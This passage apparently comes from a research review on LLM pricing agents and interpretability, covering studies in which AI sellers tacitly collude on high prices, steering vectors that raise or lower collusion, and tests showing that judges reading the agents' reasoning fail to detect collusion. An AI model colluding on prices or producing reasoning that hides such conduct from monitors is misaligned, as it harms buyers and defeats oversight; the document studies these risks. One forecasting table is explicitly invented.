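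The direction fits a strategy of punishing price cuts, but the punishment is too weak to deter them. Suppose both sellers charge $1.925 and one permanently cuts its price to $1.66. According to the equation, the other would eventually lower its price to about $1.87. The seller that made the cut would then earn 39 per round instead of 34, so the cut would be profitable even in the long run.

The agents may therefore have expected harsher retaliation than they delivered. They might also respond more strongly to large price cuts than the equation implies, since it describes the average response to whatever price changes occurred in these games.

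### Replications and differences between agents

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Abdullah Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found similar but weaker results. The profit wording again led to higher prices, with 76% of games ending above the competitive level but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the undercutting wording, the average price was below the competitive level.

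The agents that reacted more strongly to each other had lower prices, the reverse of what Fish and colleagues found. The coefficient on the rival's last price was 0.077 with the profit wording and 0.165 with the undercutting wording. This result counts against retaliation as a general explanation for high prices. However, the DeepSeek agents settled on a price early and barely changed it, which makes their responses hard to measure.

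How high prices go also depends on the model. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, ran nine models in the same market without the notes. The prompt gave each agent only the previous round's prices and its own total profit. Averaged over two wordings, the profit gain was 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.56 for GPT-5 and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the six open-weight models, only Mistral 7B had a positive average, at 0.18. Llama-3.1-8B averaged −2.20, which is only possible if it often sold below cost.

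Differences between sellers can weaken collusion. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent given the profit wording with one given the undercutting wording, both still priced above the competitive level. But the agent with the profit wording charged less than it did against a copy of itself, and it earned less than its rival. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a patient agent charges less when its partner is short-sighted.

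A third seller had a larger effect. Garra added one that drew its price at random from around the old competitive level and ignored what the others did. The two DeepSeek agents then charged $1.33 with the profit wording and $1.29 with the undercutting wording, both below the competitive price in this market of about $1.38. In Lee and Park's study, adding a third copy of the same model cut the profit gain from 0.98 to 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.56 to 0.27 for GPT-5. The three-seller averages each come from six games, and the results varied widely between games.

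### Building a steering vector from simulated futures

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Riemer and colleagues (2026) steered the agents' activations. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small 28-layer model trained to imitate the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Because the model writes out its reasoning before it names a price, the researchers left out the notes.

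This steering vector came from the model's own play, and the researchers chose the examples based on what happened afterwards. Most vectors in earlier sections came from text written to show a trait.

1. Two copies of the model play ten games of 300 rounds, with an instruction to maximise long-run profit.
2. The researchers return to each round and simulate ten different continuations, each ten rounds long. This comes to 300,000 simulated rounds.
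3. They average the profit gain over the ten continuations to estimate how collusive the game is likely to become from that point.
4. They select the 50 moves most favourable to collusion and the 50 most favourable to competition. They exclude the first two rounds, which always have an unusually large effect.
5. They run the prompt and the written reasoning for each selected move through the model again. From the activations on the reasoning only, they compute a mean-difference vector at each layer, collusive minus competitive, and scale it to length one.

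The paper describes step 4 in two ways. In the main text, the researchers select the moves followed by the largest changes in expected profit gain. If the continuations average 0.30 before a move and 0.45 after it, the move scores +0.15. In the appendix, they select the rounds with the highest and lowest expected profit gain.

The second method would mostly select rounds in which prices were already high or already low. The reasoning would contain many numbers such as 1.85 in the high-price rounds and 1.45 in the low-price rounds, so the resulting vector could represent the prices themselves rather than a reason for choosing them.

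Riemer and colleagues tested steering at four layers and measured the correlation between steering strength and average profit gain at each. It was 0.97 at layer 18, 0.81 at layer 12, about zero at layer 26, and negative but not statistically significant at layer 0. They therefore chose layer 18, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

They also measured how well each layer separated the two groups of examples, but the paper reports the result inconsistently. Separation is high at the first and last layers according to the main text, and strongest between layers 12 and 22 according to the appendix. The steering results are therefore the better reason for choosing layer 18. Those results come from the same game as the main results, so the tests in other settings matter more than usual.

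### Prices at different steering strengths

The researchers added the vector at every token the model generated but not at the prompt tokens. They steered both sellers and ran 20 games at each strength. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The last column gives the probability that an unsteered copy of the model would answer "Yes" when asked whether the reasoning showed collusion.

| Steering strength | Average price | Profit gain (Δ) | Judged probability of collusion |
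|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | $1.494 ± 0.013 | 0.013 ± 0.042 | 32.4% |
| −35 | $1.506 ± 0.025 | 0.045 ± 0.073 | 33.6% |
| −15 | $1.529 ± 0.051 | 0.162 ± 0.154 | 32.8% |
| 0 | $1.669 ± 0.070 | 0.442 ± 0.136 | 34.3% |
| +15 | $1.675 ± 0.121 | 0.400 ± 0.221 | 33.5% |
| +35 | $1.738 ± 0.083 | 0.625 ± 0.111 | 32.4% |
| +50 | $1.766 ± 0.026 | 0.781 ± 0.044 | 33.7% |

At a steering strength of −50, the sellers earned almost exactly the competitive profit, and at +50 they earned more than three-quarters of the extra profit available to a monopoly. A strength of +15 made no clear difference.

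Steering at +50 seems to increase Δ partly by making prices steadier, as well as by raising them. If both sellers always charged the average price, Δ would be 0.63 without steering and 0.85 at +50. The actual values were 0.44 and 0.78, so the unsteered sellers lost much more profit to uneven pricing.

The result at −50 may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the vector made the agents stay close to the previous price. Every game began with an invented round in which both prices were within five cents of the competitive level, so such a vector would keep prices near $1.47 even if it did nothing to make the agents compete. Starting some games at $1.90 would test this. Sellers steered at −50 would bring the price down if the vector promotes competition, but would stay at $1.90 if it only holds prices in place. A vector that only holds prices in place would keep them high in a market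 that was already collusive.

Prompting worked much worse than steering in this model. When Riemer and colleagues told the agents to avoid collusion, Δ fell to 0.19, but the average price rose to $1.90. Buyers paid more and sellers earned less. In GPT-5.4, however, the same instruction lowered the average price from $1.55 to $1.47, the competitive level. Steering may therefore outperform prompting only in small models that follow the instruction poorly.

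In one study, changing the sellers' incentives also lowered prices. Garra subtracted expected damages for overcharging from the profits reported to the DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, without telling them why. With the profit wording, this lowered the average price from $1.73 to $1.51, while a warning in the prompt that the market was monitored lowered it only to $1.58.

### Some agents, three firms, other prices and other models

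A regulator might be able to steer only some of the sellers in a market. Riemer and colleagues report their tests of this case as correlations between steering strength and the average outcome. The correlations measure how consistently prices and profits changed with steering strength, but not how much they changed.

| Sellers steered | Correlation with price | Correlation with profit gain |
|---|---|---|
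| 1 of 2 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.54 (not significant) | 0.49 (not significant) |
| 2 of 3 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The vector came from games with two sellers, so the results with three are evidence that it works beyond that setting. Steering only one of the three sellers had no reliable effect on the market, perhaps because the other two could keep prices high on their own.

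A firm wouldn't necessarily earn less by steering its agent towards competition. If two sellers both charged $1.67, the unsteered average, each would earn about 30 per round. If one of them charged $1.49 instead, it would still earn about 30, while its rival would earn about 20. The first firm would earn less only if its rival also lowered its price.

The researchers also multiplied the price scale by 3.2 and by 10. With both sellers steered, the correlation with profit gain was 0.97 at the 3.2× scale and 0.86 at the 10× scale. The correlation with price was 0.89 at the 3.2× scale but only 0.46 at the 10× scale, which is not significant. At the largest scale, steering evidently changed profits without consistently changing the average price, which again suggests that it affected how steadily or sensibly the agents priced.

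The competitive prices listed for these tests don't match the paper's demand formula. At a cost of $3.20, for example, the formula gives $4.71, but the paper lists $3.69. This makes the absolute values of Δ at these scales unreliable, though it doesn't change the correlations for a given set of profits.

The team ran the same 100 pieces of reasoning through five Qwen3 models and built a new vector in each. Steering strength and profit gain were strongly correlated in the four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, but the correlation wasn't significant in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. At a steering strength of −50, Δ was between −0.01 and 0.06 in all five. The paper doesn't give the models' unsteered prices, so it's unclear how far steering moved them. These games may also have started near the competitive price, in which case the alternative explanation for the −50 result applies to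 them too.

### What the written reasoning reveals

Riemer and colleagues conclude that pricing agents' reasoning is separable from their behaviour, and that monitoring what the agents write before they choose a price can't reliably detect collusion. In the main table, the judged probability of collusion stayed between 32% and 34% while profits went from competitive to nearly monopolistic.

They repeated the test with seven judge models, which also scored the likelihood of collusion from 1 to 10. Across all judges, neither measure was significantly correlated with steering strength. However, combining the judges hides clear trends in some of them:

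| Judge | Score at −50 | Score at 0 | Score at +50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.60 | 6.21 | 3.22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.66 | 3.54 | 2.68 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.17 | 2.45 | 2.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.67 | 2.84 | 2.77 |

With Llama and GPT-OSS-120B as judges, the score fell at every step as the market became more collusive. Steering therefore altered the text in a way that changed these judges' scores, but in the wrong direction. This may be because an agent trying to undercut its rival has to write a lot about the rival's price, which a judge may misclassify as coordination.

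An overseer who trusted these judges would investigate the wrong sellers. An overseer with examples from markets with known outcomes could instead train a classifier on the text, which might do much better. The Qwen3 results support this, because those models' vectors came from the same written reasoning, so the text must contain some difference between collusive and competitive moves that other models can represent.

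The question put to the judges may also be part of the problem. They had to say whether the agent was colluding with its competitor, but tacit collusion needs no agreement. One passage they rated as collusive included the words "the best strategy is to match the competitor's price". A seller could write that without intending to cooperate, and whether matching harms buyers depends on the price being matched.

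Lee and Park measured the accuracy of unsteered models' reasoning in two ways. First, they extracted causal claims, such as that the rival's price affects the agent's own, and compared them with statistical relationships in the game data. Second, they labelled each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral based on its wording, and gave the agent's price one of the same labels by comparing it with the rival's previous price. They then measured how much the proportions of each label differed between the reasoning and the prices, on a scale from 0 (identical proportions) to 1 (no overlap).

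| Model (two sellers) | Profit gain (Δ) | Match between stated and actual causes | Gap between stated and actual intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Across all nine models, how accurately a model described the causes of its prices had no significant relationship with its profit gain. GPT-5 described them most accurately and still priced well above the competitive level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest profits and described the causes less accurately than GPT-5, but its stated intentions were close to its behaviour.

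An overseer who looked only for false explanations would therefore miss these sellers. But reading the reasoning may still be useful. Although Lee and Park write in their subtitle that such monitoring "cannot detect collusion", they also say that a regulator could identify coordination from the Claude models' reasoning, because it contains an explicit intention to cooperate.

Another weakness is that the intent measure counts a seller as neutral when it matches its rival's previous price, even if both are charging the monopoly price. An agent could therefore keep its price high, write nothing about cooperation and still get a perfect score for honesty.

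In both studies, prices and profits were better evidence of collusion than the agents' reasoning, but for different reasons. In the steering experiment, the judges misread or missed a change that was at least partly visible in the text. In Lee and Park's study, the reasoning was often accurate, but an accurate account of how to earn a high profit can leave out any harm to buyers.

### Goodwill, retaliation, patience or high numbers

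Riemer and colleagues selected moves by their effect on future profit, so the vector could represent anything that tends to raise that profit. It may make the model put more weight on its rival's profit or on future profit, predict retaliation for price cuts, or simply choose high numbers.

**Goodwill.** Under the earlier welfare-weight formula, the average prices at steering strengths of −50, 0 and +50 correspond to weights of about 0.05, 0.42 and 0.61 on the rival's profit. But the prompt never included the rival's profit, and the instructions covered only the user's own. Prices also levelled off near the competitive price under negative steering, whereas pushing goodwill below zero should have produced spite and even lower prices.

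The vector may work by changing the model's fear of retaliation. The experiment with implanted notes shows that worries about price wars can raise GPT-4's prices. Removing such a worry would lower prices only to the competitive level, which fits the result at −50. But no one has yet shown that the vector changes what the 7B model expects its rival to do.

**Patience.** Fish and colleagues added a statement to the undercutting wording that profit received sooner is always preferable. The average price barely changed, from $1.689 to $1.685. This is only weak evidence against patience as an explanation for the agents' prices, because in the earlier example even a seller that values next round's profit at 40% of today's is patient enough to keep its price high. The statement also made the agents' plans 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, which may have offset any effect of impatience.

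The vector does not seem to have simply favoured large numbers. That should have raised prices at every scale, but the correlation with price was weak when costs were $10. The average price at +50 also stayed below the monopoly level, although the prompt gave $2.89 as the most any customer would pay. The vector could still have favoured numbers that were common in the collusive examples, such as 1.8 or 1.9.

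A few changes to the game would separate these explanations. The table shows what positive steering should do in each case.

| Test | Goodwill | Fear of retaliation | Patience | High numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original repeated game | Raises price | Raises price | Raises price | Raises price |
| Single round with no future | Raises price | No change | No change | Raises price |
| Repeated game in which the agent enters a discount from $2.89 | Raises price | Raises price | Raises price | Lowers price |
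| Choice between profit now and more profit later, with no rival | No change | No change | Waits more often | No change |

In the third test, a price of $1.90 becomes a discount of $0.99, so a preference for high numbers would lower the price. The auctions in Fish and colleagues' study offer a similar test, because two bidders repeatedly compete for an item worth the same to both and profit by keeping their bids low. A vector for collusion should lower the bids, while a vector for high numbers should raise them. In the fourth test, the model should answer with a letter so that a preference for high numbers can't affect its choice.

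The researchers could test fear of retaliation more directly by asking the steered model to predict its rival's next price if the model cut its own price to $1.60. Positive steering should lower that prediction. They should also repeat each test with random vectors of the same length, since the paper reports no such comparison.

Goodwill also predicts behaviour outside pricing. In the four-player public goods game with a return of 0.4, a player contributes only if its welfare weight is above 0.5. If the weights are right, the unsteered model (0.42) should contribute nothing and the model steered at +50 (0.61) should contribute everything.

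## What a steering effect or a probe score can establish

The pricing results show only that adding the vector changed prices and profits. Using them to predict public goods contributions assumes that the vector also changed how much the model values its rival's profit. Five claims about a trait such as altruism are worth separating because each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
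|---|---|
| The trait can be decoded | A probe separates altruistic from selfish cases in games and wordings it wasn't trained on |
| Pushing on it changes behaviour | Adding the direction changes choices more than random vectors that disturb the model equally |
| The model normally uses it | Changing the activity already present along the direction alters the choice under a neutral prompt |
| It is the same trait across games | One welfare weight fits the choices in every game, including games where the kinder answer is the smaller number |
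| Its reading predicts unsteered choices | Readings from some games forecast choices in new ones better than cheaper methods do |

### A preference for sooner or later rewards

A trait can pass several of these tests and still be of little help in predicting what the model will choose. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 trades off early rewards against later ones. A linear probe at layer 26 distinguished short-term from long-term answers with a score of 99.2%. Steering at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Activation patching identified a few components with large effects on the choice, including the attention part of layer 24. These results give some evidence that the preference can be decoded, that it can be steered, and that the model uses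 it in normal operation.

The researchers then offered the model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline. With a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller reward could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger one 47% to 53% of the time, and its answer depended largely on the order of the options. Its preference was stable when the prompt gave no deadline, so it may have failed to apply the deadline rather than lacked a preference. Either way, an overseer who had decoded the time horizon perfectly would have predicted the model's choices poorly.

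High probe scores are also easy to get in layers 19 to 31, where a probe could decode an unrelated variable, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, with a score of about 95%.

To test whether a model normally uses an altruism direction, a researcher could hold the reading κ at the same value in every prompt. On the scale where the altruistic mean is 1 and the selfish mean is −1, subtracting κ/2 times v moves an activation to the midpoint. The earlier example activation (1, 0, 1), with κ = −0.2 and v = (2, 0, −1), becomes (1.2, 0, 0.9), and its dot product with v is 1.5, halfway between the values for the two means. Suppose the model gives $50 under one neutral wording and $15 under another. If the gap remains after this change, the direction doesn't explain it. If the gap disappears, the direction probably contributes to it, provided that the same change along random directions doesn't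 remove the gap too.

### Vectors that push some answers the wrong way

Steering can shift behaviour in one direction on average but have the opposite effect under many wordings. For example, if it raises a gift by $20 under two-thirds of wordings and lowers it by $10 under the rest, the average gift rises by $10.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found such reversals in an older model, Llama 2-7B-Chat. Braun built mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviours, using 250 multiple-choice questions for each, and tested them on 500 new questions. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. The worst vectors did no better than a vector with no consistent effect, which would lower the probability about half the time. These figures overstate how often the model's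 answer changed, because they include shifts too small to change it.

Two measurements on the training pairs indicated which behaviours would respond well to steering. The first is directional agreement, or how closely the difference within each pair points the same way as the average difference. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, which makes the average shorter. For example, (3, 4) and (3, −4) each have length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3. A typical difference was more than four times as long as the average vector for the behaviours that were hardest to steer, and about twice as long for the easiest. The second measurement is d′, the separation between the two groups along the vector, which Hundia and colleagues used to choose a layer.

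Researchers could compute both measurements for an altruism direction before running any games. But these measurements rank whole behaviours and don't identify the prompts on which steering will backfire. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examines individual failures. In the most common type, which made up 30% to 90% of failures, the prompt already had a negative reading along the direction. The paper interprets this as the model not representing the concept for that prompt. Another 10% to 27% occurred where the model was highly sensitive to small disturbances.

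Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. Some pairs of these vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.07 (0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction), but they worked about equally well on average and mostly succeeded on the same behaviours. Two laboratories could therefore find very different "altruism directions" that both increase giving. They should compare the effects on the same set of prompts, rather than the angle between the vectors, to learn whether the directions represent the same trait. In Braun's data, those effects often disagreed on individual questions.

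### The best direction to read and the best to steer

Probes give less weight to noisier activation values, but steering may still need to change them. Suppose altruistic and selfish activations differ by (1, 1) on average, and the variance within each group is 1 for the first value and 9 for the second. The best linear probe weights each value by its average difference divided by its variance, which gives (1, 0.11). Steering along that direction would leave the second value almost unchanged.

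Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these extremes:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, scaled to length one.

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes the variation within the groups, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the best probe, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. In the example, setting λ to the average variance of 5 gives a direction proportional to (1, 0.43).

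The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, with truthfulness and sentiment as the two main concepts. To compare directions fairly, they measured how much steering along each one changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences, and compared the steering effects where that change was the same size.

Probes worked best when λ was about equal to the average variance, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference scored 0.60 to 0.89 on the same activations. Steering worked best with directions much closer to the mean difference, where λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best probe was.

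The size of the mismatch depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than either. Much of that advantage disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for probing and steering.

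Sun and Zhang used their altruism direction, a mean difference in activations, both to read the trait and to steer the model. The direction didn't distinguish selfish from neutral prompts, but another probe might, because a mean difference can be a poor probe even when the activations contain the information. However, the answers to those prompts also received similar altruism scores, so there may have been little difference to find.

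The best layer for steering can also differ from the best layer for reading with a probe. Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered most effectively at layers 19 to 22, several layers before the best one for reading. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports a similar gap for two of three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Sycophancy was easiest to read at layer 19 and the stakes of a situation at layer 20, but steering had the largest effect at layers 6 to 10 for both. Steering may need to happen early enough for later layers to act on the change.

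Bajwa and Poesio also compared mean-difference directions with logistic-regression probes. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression detected the behaviour best in new settings and the mean difference steered best. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, where a mean difference taken at the last token detected it best and a type of logistic regression steered best. But they never steered with that last-token direction, and the sycophantic and honest answers differed mainly in their final word, so the reversal may come from how they built the directions rather than from sycophancy itself.

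### Changing a judgement without changing an action

Steering can change how a model judges someone's behaviour without changing how the model acts. Bajwa and Poesio tested both. In the judgement test, the model read a conversation and answered yes or no to a question such as whether the assistant had been deceptive. The researchers steered only the part of the model's activations that belonged to the conversation. They measured the effect as

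(steered − unsteered) / (target − unsteered),

where each term is the average probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and "target" means conversations that really show the behaviour. A value of 1 therefore means that steering made an ordinary conversation look as deceptive as a truly deceptive one. In the action test, the model wrote its own reply under steering, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the reply from 1 to 10.

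For high stakes in real conversations, steering at a coefficient of 2 shifted the judgement by 1.34, more than the full gap, but raised the rating of the model's own replies only from 1.67 to 2.38. Steering towards sycophancy at a coefficient of 1 raised the rating from about 1 to 9.71 but moved the judgement away from sycophancy. Coherence also fell to 2.88 out of 10, so the high rating may partly reflect incoherent text. Each rating averages only 24 replies, and the researchers didn't check the judge's ratings against human ratings.

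Steering with an altruism direction could change the splits a model offers or only how it describes them. It might make the model more likely to call a split generous without making it more likely to offer a generous split.

Negative steering had no consistent effect in this study. The researchers always started from examples that lacked the behaviour, so they were using a negative coefficient to reduce something the model wasn't showing.

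### Changes in style that other players can see

In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for unintended changes in the text of steered answers. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT on 11 behaviours, including wealth-seeking and a preference for immediate rewards. A language model scored each answer on 15 features of style and argument for which its scores had agreed reasonably well with a human rater's.

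Of 495 comparisons between steered and unsteered text, 424 showed a statistically significant change. Ambiguity increased in 94% of the comparisons for that feature, and contradiction increased in 91% of its comparisons. Other effects varied more; for example, answers became less formal in 46% of comparisons and more formal in 30%. Researchers often check for damage by measuring how predictable the text is, but this measure was only weakly related to most of these features.

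If a steered buyer gets a better price, the seller may have responded to changes in the style of the buyer's message rather than to the offer. Researchers can check this by keeping the steered buyer's offer and having an unsteered model rewrite the message around it.

Adarsh and colleagues tried correcting the style directly by adding a second vector for the affected feature. This returned the feature to its original score in 78% of cases, and the model's preferred answer stayed the same in about 93% of those. The success rate would likely be lower in practice, because the researchers tried several strengths on each answer and counted a success if any of them worked. They also selected answers in which steering had moved the feature from one end of the scale to the other. Still, the method could help test whether tone explains a steering effect. If an altruism vector improves the terms of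 a deal, and the improvement vanishes once a second vector restores the original tone, the tone was probably responsible.

### Inferring a utility function from choices

Economists fit utility functions to people's choices and check whether the fitted values remain the same in other situations.

Cook and colleagues fitted a version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula to open models with 7 billion or more parameters, using the dictator game. If the model gives away a share p of the money, its utility is

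U = (1 − p) − guilt × max(1 − 2p, 0) − envy × max(2p − 1, 0),

and the probability of each p is proportional to exp(U/noise). They estimated all three numbers and concluded that most of the models dislike inequality more than people do.

With this formula, choices in the dictator game can't determine guilt, envy and noise separately. Below an even split, the choices depend only on (2 × guilt − 1)/noise, and above it only on (1 + 2 × envy)/noise. Many combinations of the three parameters give the same two values. The first row below shows the published estimates for Microsoft's Phi 4, converted from logarithms, and the other rows are calculated to give the same two values.

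| Guilt | Envy | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 0.71 | 0 | 0.07 |

All three rows predict the same choices, including an even split about 42% of the time if the model chooses in steps of 10%. The game is therefore no evidence that Phi 4 feels envy as this formula defines it. The conclusion about guilt is safer, because every row has guilt above 0.5, while Cook and colleagues cite human averages of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 for both parameters.

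Comparing two games with different prices of giving would separate guilt from noise. If the recipient gets $4 for every dollar given up, the choices below an even split depend on (5 × guilt − 1)/noise instead.

Cook and colleagues also compared three ways of changing a model's generosity. Disguising the game, for example as a currency trade, worked, but it took considerable trial and error to find effective disguises. Steering vectors, which they call control vectors, allowed finer adjustment. Personas were much less reliable. When the models were given 60 fictional personas with different jobs and backgrounds, the persona explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% in each of the other six models.

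Their "pie game" could serve as a control for steering. One player divides the money into two shares and the other chooses which to take. A selfish divider and a fair one should both split the money equally, and the models did so without steering. A vector that changes only the balance between fairness and self-interest should leave the answer at half, while one that favours small numbers would lower it.

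### Preferences that depend on the menu

A fitted utility function is useful only if the model's choices are consistent enough for one to describe them. Cook and colleagues also gave models a job-search problem in which an unemployed worker receives a daily benefit and one wage offer a day. Accepting an offer fixes the wage permanently. Accepting a wage below the benefit is therefore a mistake however patient the worker is, yet nearly all the models sometimes made it. Larger models tended to make it less often, but the reasoning versions of Phi 4 did worse than the ordinary version.

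Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested consistency more systematically in 12 models. Each model chose between investments with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent. The researchers assumed the utility function

V = μ − b(σ² + μ²),

where a larger b means more aversion to risk. For the open models they estimated b from the scores the model assigned to the answers "A" and "B", so they didn't need to sample many choices.

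All 12 models were risk-averse, with b ranging from about 0.003 for Qwen3-8B to 0.011 for Ministral-3-8B. Suppose one investment returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, and another returns 6% with a standard deviation of 15%. The first is better if b is below about 0.0054, so the riskier investment is better under the function fitted to Qwen3-8B, and the safer one is better under the function fitted to Ministral-3-8B.

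The models always favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and their rankings rarely contradicted each other. The models did much worse when the researchers changed something that shouldn't matter. Most models strongly favoured one label when two investments were identical. Adding an inferior third investment also changed the odds between the original two. On the scale Buchanan and Foster use, 1 means no change and 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.50 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.12.

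Llama-3.1-8B did best on both tests, but this may not mean its preferences are more stable. Its scores for the options barely changed with their value, and a model that chose at random would pass both tests perfectly. Researchers should therefore report both how consistent a model is and how strongly it responds to the payoffs.

The same checks apply to steering. A vector that increases the share of generous choices from 50% to 70% might only make the model prefer answer A. Swapping the labels would reveal this, and adding an option that nobody should want would show whether the steered preference depends on which other options are offered.

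### Turning a steering coefficient into a welfare weight

A steering coefficient has no natural unit, so a reader can't tell from a coefficient of, say, 2 how generous the model has become. A researcher can convert the coefficient into a welfare weight by finding the price at which the model stops helping.

The model has $100 and its partner has $50. The model can do nothing, or give up c dollars to bring its partner $10. With a welfare weight of w, helping changes the model's utility by 10w − c. If P is the probability of helping,

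ln(P / (1 − P)) = k(10w − c),

where a larger k means fewer random choices. The left-hand side is called the log-odds.

1. At each steering coefficient, the researcher tries values of c from −$5 to $10. A negative c means that the model gets paid when its partner receives the $10, which a spiteful model might still refuse.
2. The researcher presents each choice in both orders and averages the log-odds of helping, to remove any constant preference for the first or second option.
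3. The researcher fits a straight line and finds the price at which the log-odds are zero. Dividing this price by 10 gives w.

Suppose that at a coefficient of 2, the log-odds are 2.5 when helping costs $2 and −1.5 when it costs $6. They fall by 1 per dollar, so k = 1, and they reach zero at $4.50, so w = 0.45.

| Steering coefficient | Price at which the model is indifferent | Welfare weight | Four-player public goods it should contribute to |
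|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | 0.10 | None of the three |
| 1 | $2.50 | 0.25 | Return of 0.6 |
| 2 | $4.50 | 0.45 | Returns of 0.5 and 0.6 |
| 3 | $5.50 | 0.55 | Returns of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 |

The last column follows from the earlier formula for public goods, which gives thresholds of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.22 at returns of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the model contributes in different games from those predicted by its weight from the helping task, that weight doesn't carry over to public goods, even if steering increases generosity in both tasks.

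Varying the price also separates altruism from random choice. At a price of $6, the model in the example helps 18% of the time. If stronger steering halved k but left w at 0.45, the model would help 32% of the time at $6 and less often than before at $2. A researcher who tested only the $6 price would mistake the extra randomness for altruism.

Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards admitting that they didn't know the answer to a factual question. Admissions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points on those it gave consistently. In two of the three models, random vectors also raised admissions on the inconsistent answers, by 7 and 9 points. A vector may therefore have a larger effect in a game where the model is nearly indifferent than it would elsewhere.

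The researcher should repeat the calibration with the model starting at $50 and its partner at $100. An inequity-averse model would have a higher weight when ahead than when behind, so a single number wouldn't describe it. The conversion also applies only to the model, layer and prompt format that produced it, so it should be checked again for new wordings.

Researchers should compare steering with a plain instruction, such as "treat each dollar your partner receives as worth 45 cents to you". If the prompted model shows that weight in the helping task and contributes to public goods when that weight makes contributing worthwhile, steering offers little extra control.

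### A forecasting test

Calibration tests the claim that steering changes one trait across games. It doesn't show whether a probe score can predict what an unsteered model will do. To test that, researchers must predict the choices of many models before seeing those choices.

1. **Collect the models.** They could use 40 or more open models, including fine-tuned versions and checkpoints from different stages of training. They would set aside whole model families for the final test, since versions of one model tend to behave alike.
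2. **Take the readings.** Each model sees a set of giving games and helping tasks without steering. The researchers record the altruism reading at the end of the prompt, before the model answers.
3. **Fit the forecast.** Using only some of the families, they learn how readings relate to choices in several other games. They then fix the formula, layer and token position.
4. **Predict new games.** For the remaining families, they forecast choices in games that played no part in the fitting. These should include public goods with different returns, a shared resource where taking less is kinder, and an ultimatum game in which the model is the responder.
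5. **Compare the errors.** They give every competing method the same games and a similar budget.

Some of the models could be trained to have known preferences. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched both targets. Researchers could similarly train copies to have welfare weights of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and check that the readings put them in the right order. This would be only a basic check, because training might leave a signal that ordinary models lack.

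The number of models matters more than the number of prompts per model. To be statistically significant, a correlation between readings and choices has to exceed about 0.58 with 12 independent models, or about 0.31 with 40.

The competing methods should include these:

- **Behavioural testing.** Researchers estimate each model's welfare weight and randomness from its choices in the first set of games. For open models, they should use the probabilities of the possible answers as well as the answers themselves.
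- **Asking the model.** The model states how much it would contribute in the new game, or rates its own concern for others. *Don't Ask* (2026) notes that asking people about a behaviour can change how often they do it, so the question should come in a separate conversation from the game.
- **A prompted forecaster.** Another language model reads the first set of choices and the rules of the new game, and predicts what the tested model will do.
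- **The average.** Every model gets the same forecast, based on the average choice of the models used for fitting.

The errors below are invented, and show how the results might look.

| Method | Average error in predicted contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average of other models | 30 |
| Asking the model | 25 |
| Activation reading | 20 |
| Behavioural testing | 18 |
| Prompted forecaster | 17 |
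| Behavioural testing and activation reading | 14 |

In this example, the reading is less accurate than behavioural testing but still useful, because adding it cuts the error from 18 to 14 points. The prompted forecaster should also be tried in combination, since its error is smaller to begin with.

### Objections to the test

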